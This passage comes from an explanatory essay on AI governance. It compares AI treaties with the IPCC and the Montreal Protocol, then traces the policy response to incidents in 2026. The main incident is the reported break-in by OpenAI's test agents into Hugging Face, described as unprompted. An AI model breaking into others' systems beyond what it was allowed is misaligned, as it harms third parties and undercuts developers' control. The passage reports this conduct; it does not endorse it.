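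According to the paper's abstract, existential risk ranked last in all demographic groups. It did slightly better in the detailed results, ranking fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups. The recommendation to talk about jobs also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

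Governments often create institutions without a mass movement. There was no mass public demand for the Bletchley summit or the IPCC, and Solomon recalls hardly any for the Kigali Amendment. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public ranks an issue low. Warnings of extinction may therefore have influenced officials in 2023 without moving most voters. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that institutions without public support are easier to dismantle, as happened to Biden's executive order.

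### Copying the IPCC or the Montreal Protocol

What allowed earlier institutions to work is a more useful guide to copying them than what they achieved, which is where proposals usually start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions for the Montreal Protocol: scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic terms that poorer countries could accept. The history of the ozone and climate cases suggests a few more.

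| What helped the original | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| **IPCC:** a large body of published research to review | Partly, but companies keep much of the best evidence private |
| **IPCC:** government officials who took part and learned from it | Only to a limited extent, since governments don't approve the main AI safety report line by line |
| **IPCC:** a danger slow enough for reports several years apart | Probably not |
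| **Montreal:** a small number of producers | Yes, for the most advanced models |
| **Montreal:** trade that governments could restrict | Yes for chips, much less for software |
| **Montreal:** substitutes within reach | No |
| **Montreal:** money for poorer countries that joined | No comparable fund |

AI compares most favorably with the earlier cases in its small number of producers. Solomon estimates that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs, and a similar number or fewer now build the most powerful AI models. This makes an agreement easier to start, though copied software could spread the technology to many more people.

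Supporters of an AI treaty sometimes make the Montreal Protocol sound harder to repeat than it was. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed it in 1987, and the rest joined later, but the Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the web page for Solomon's interview, says that all 198 members of the United Nations signed it that year. Solomon remembers the first version as little more than a freeze on production, although it also required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. The Vienna Convention is a better example of a modest start, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* calls it a "stepping stone".

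AI already has a framework treaty of sorts. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* mentions the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is legally binding and open to countries outside Europe. But that convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By March 1985, negotiators had set a date for adding limits on CFCs, while no group of governments has set a date for adding limits on dangerous AI systems.

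The Paris climate agreement lets each country choose its own target. This works tolerably for greenhouse gases because every ton of emissions avoided reduces warming a little. It might also suit harms from AI that accumulate slowly. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, one country with a weak target could allow it to happen despite the restraint of all the others.

Other writers look to industries where accidents are common enough to learn from. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, which set technical standards and rely on official investigations of accidents. People could learn a good deal from smaller failures this way, though not from a disaster that nobody survives.

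### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Nobody could point to such an event in 2023. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm. The closest parallel is the ozone hole, which showed that a predicted process was under way before anyone could show that it had made people ill. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", and OpenAI also accepted that the break-in was a warning about the risks of more capable AI.

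State officials responded first. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, as Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. On 10 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

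These two senators acted about seven weeks after the break-in became public but only two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Kapko (2026) noted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley used the new warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry. Congress is usually away in August, which may explain some of the delay. Still, much of the incident's influence in Washington seems to have come from the warning that followed it, much as the drought of 1988 and Hansen's testimony reinforced each other.

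Some federal measures were already under way. On 2 June, before the break-in, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing such models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it the next month (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

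Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify, and argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged Congress to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents. Ozone researchers could take their own measurements over Antarctica, but the public often learns of a failure inside an AI company only if the company discloses it.

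Senators also heard about an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had taken a basic security precaution. The two incidents need different rules because a person misused AI in Monterrey, whereas the agents at OpenAI had not been instructed to act as they did. If lawmakers treat them as one problem during a surge of attention, they could easily pass a law that deals with only one of them.

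Congress may not pass any such law. In 2024 a group of senators from both parties recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, and Congress did little about it. Bernie Sanders's bill goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

The courts may act sooner. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the break-in violated the state's computer-access law. The group wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Ohm told Liu that he expected "a lot of confusing case law" if legislators left such matters to existing statutes. Solomon believes that the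 fear of lawsuits helped persuade CFC makers to accept limits, but she thinks companies have always been willing to treat small penalties as a cost of doing business.
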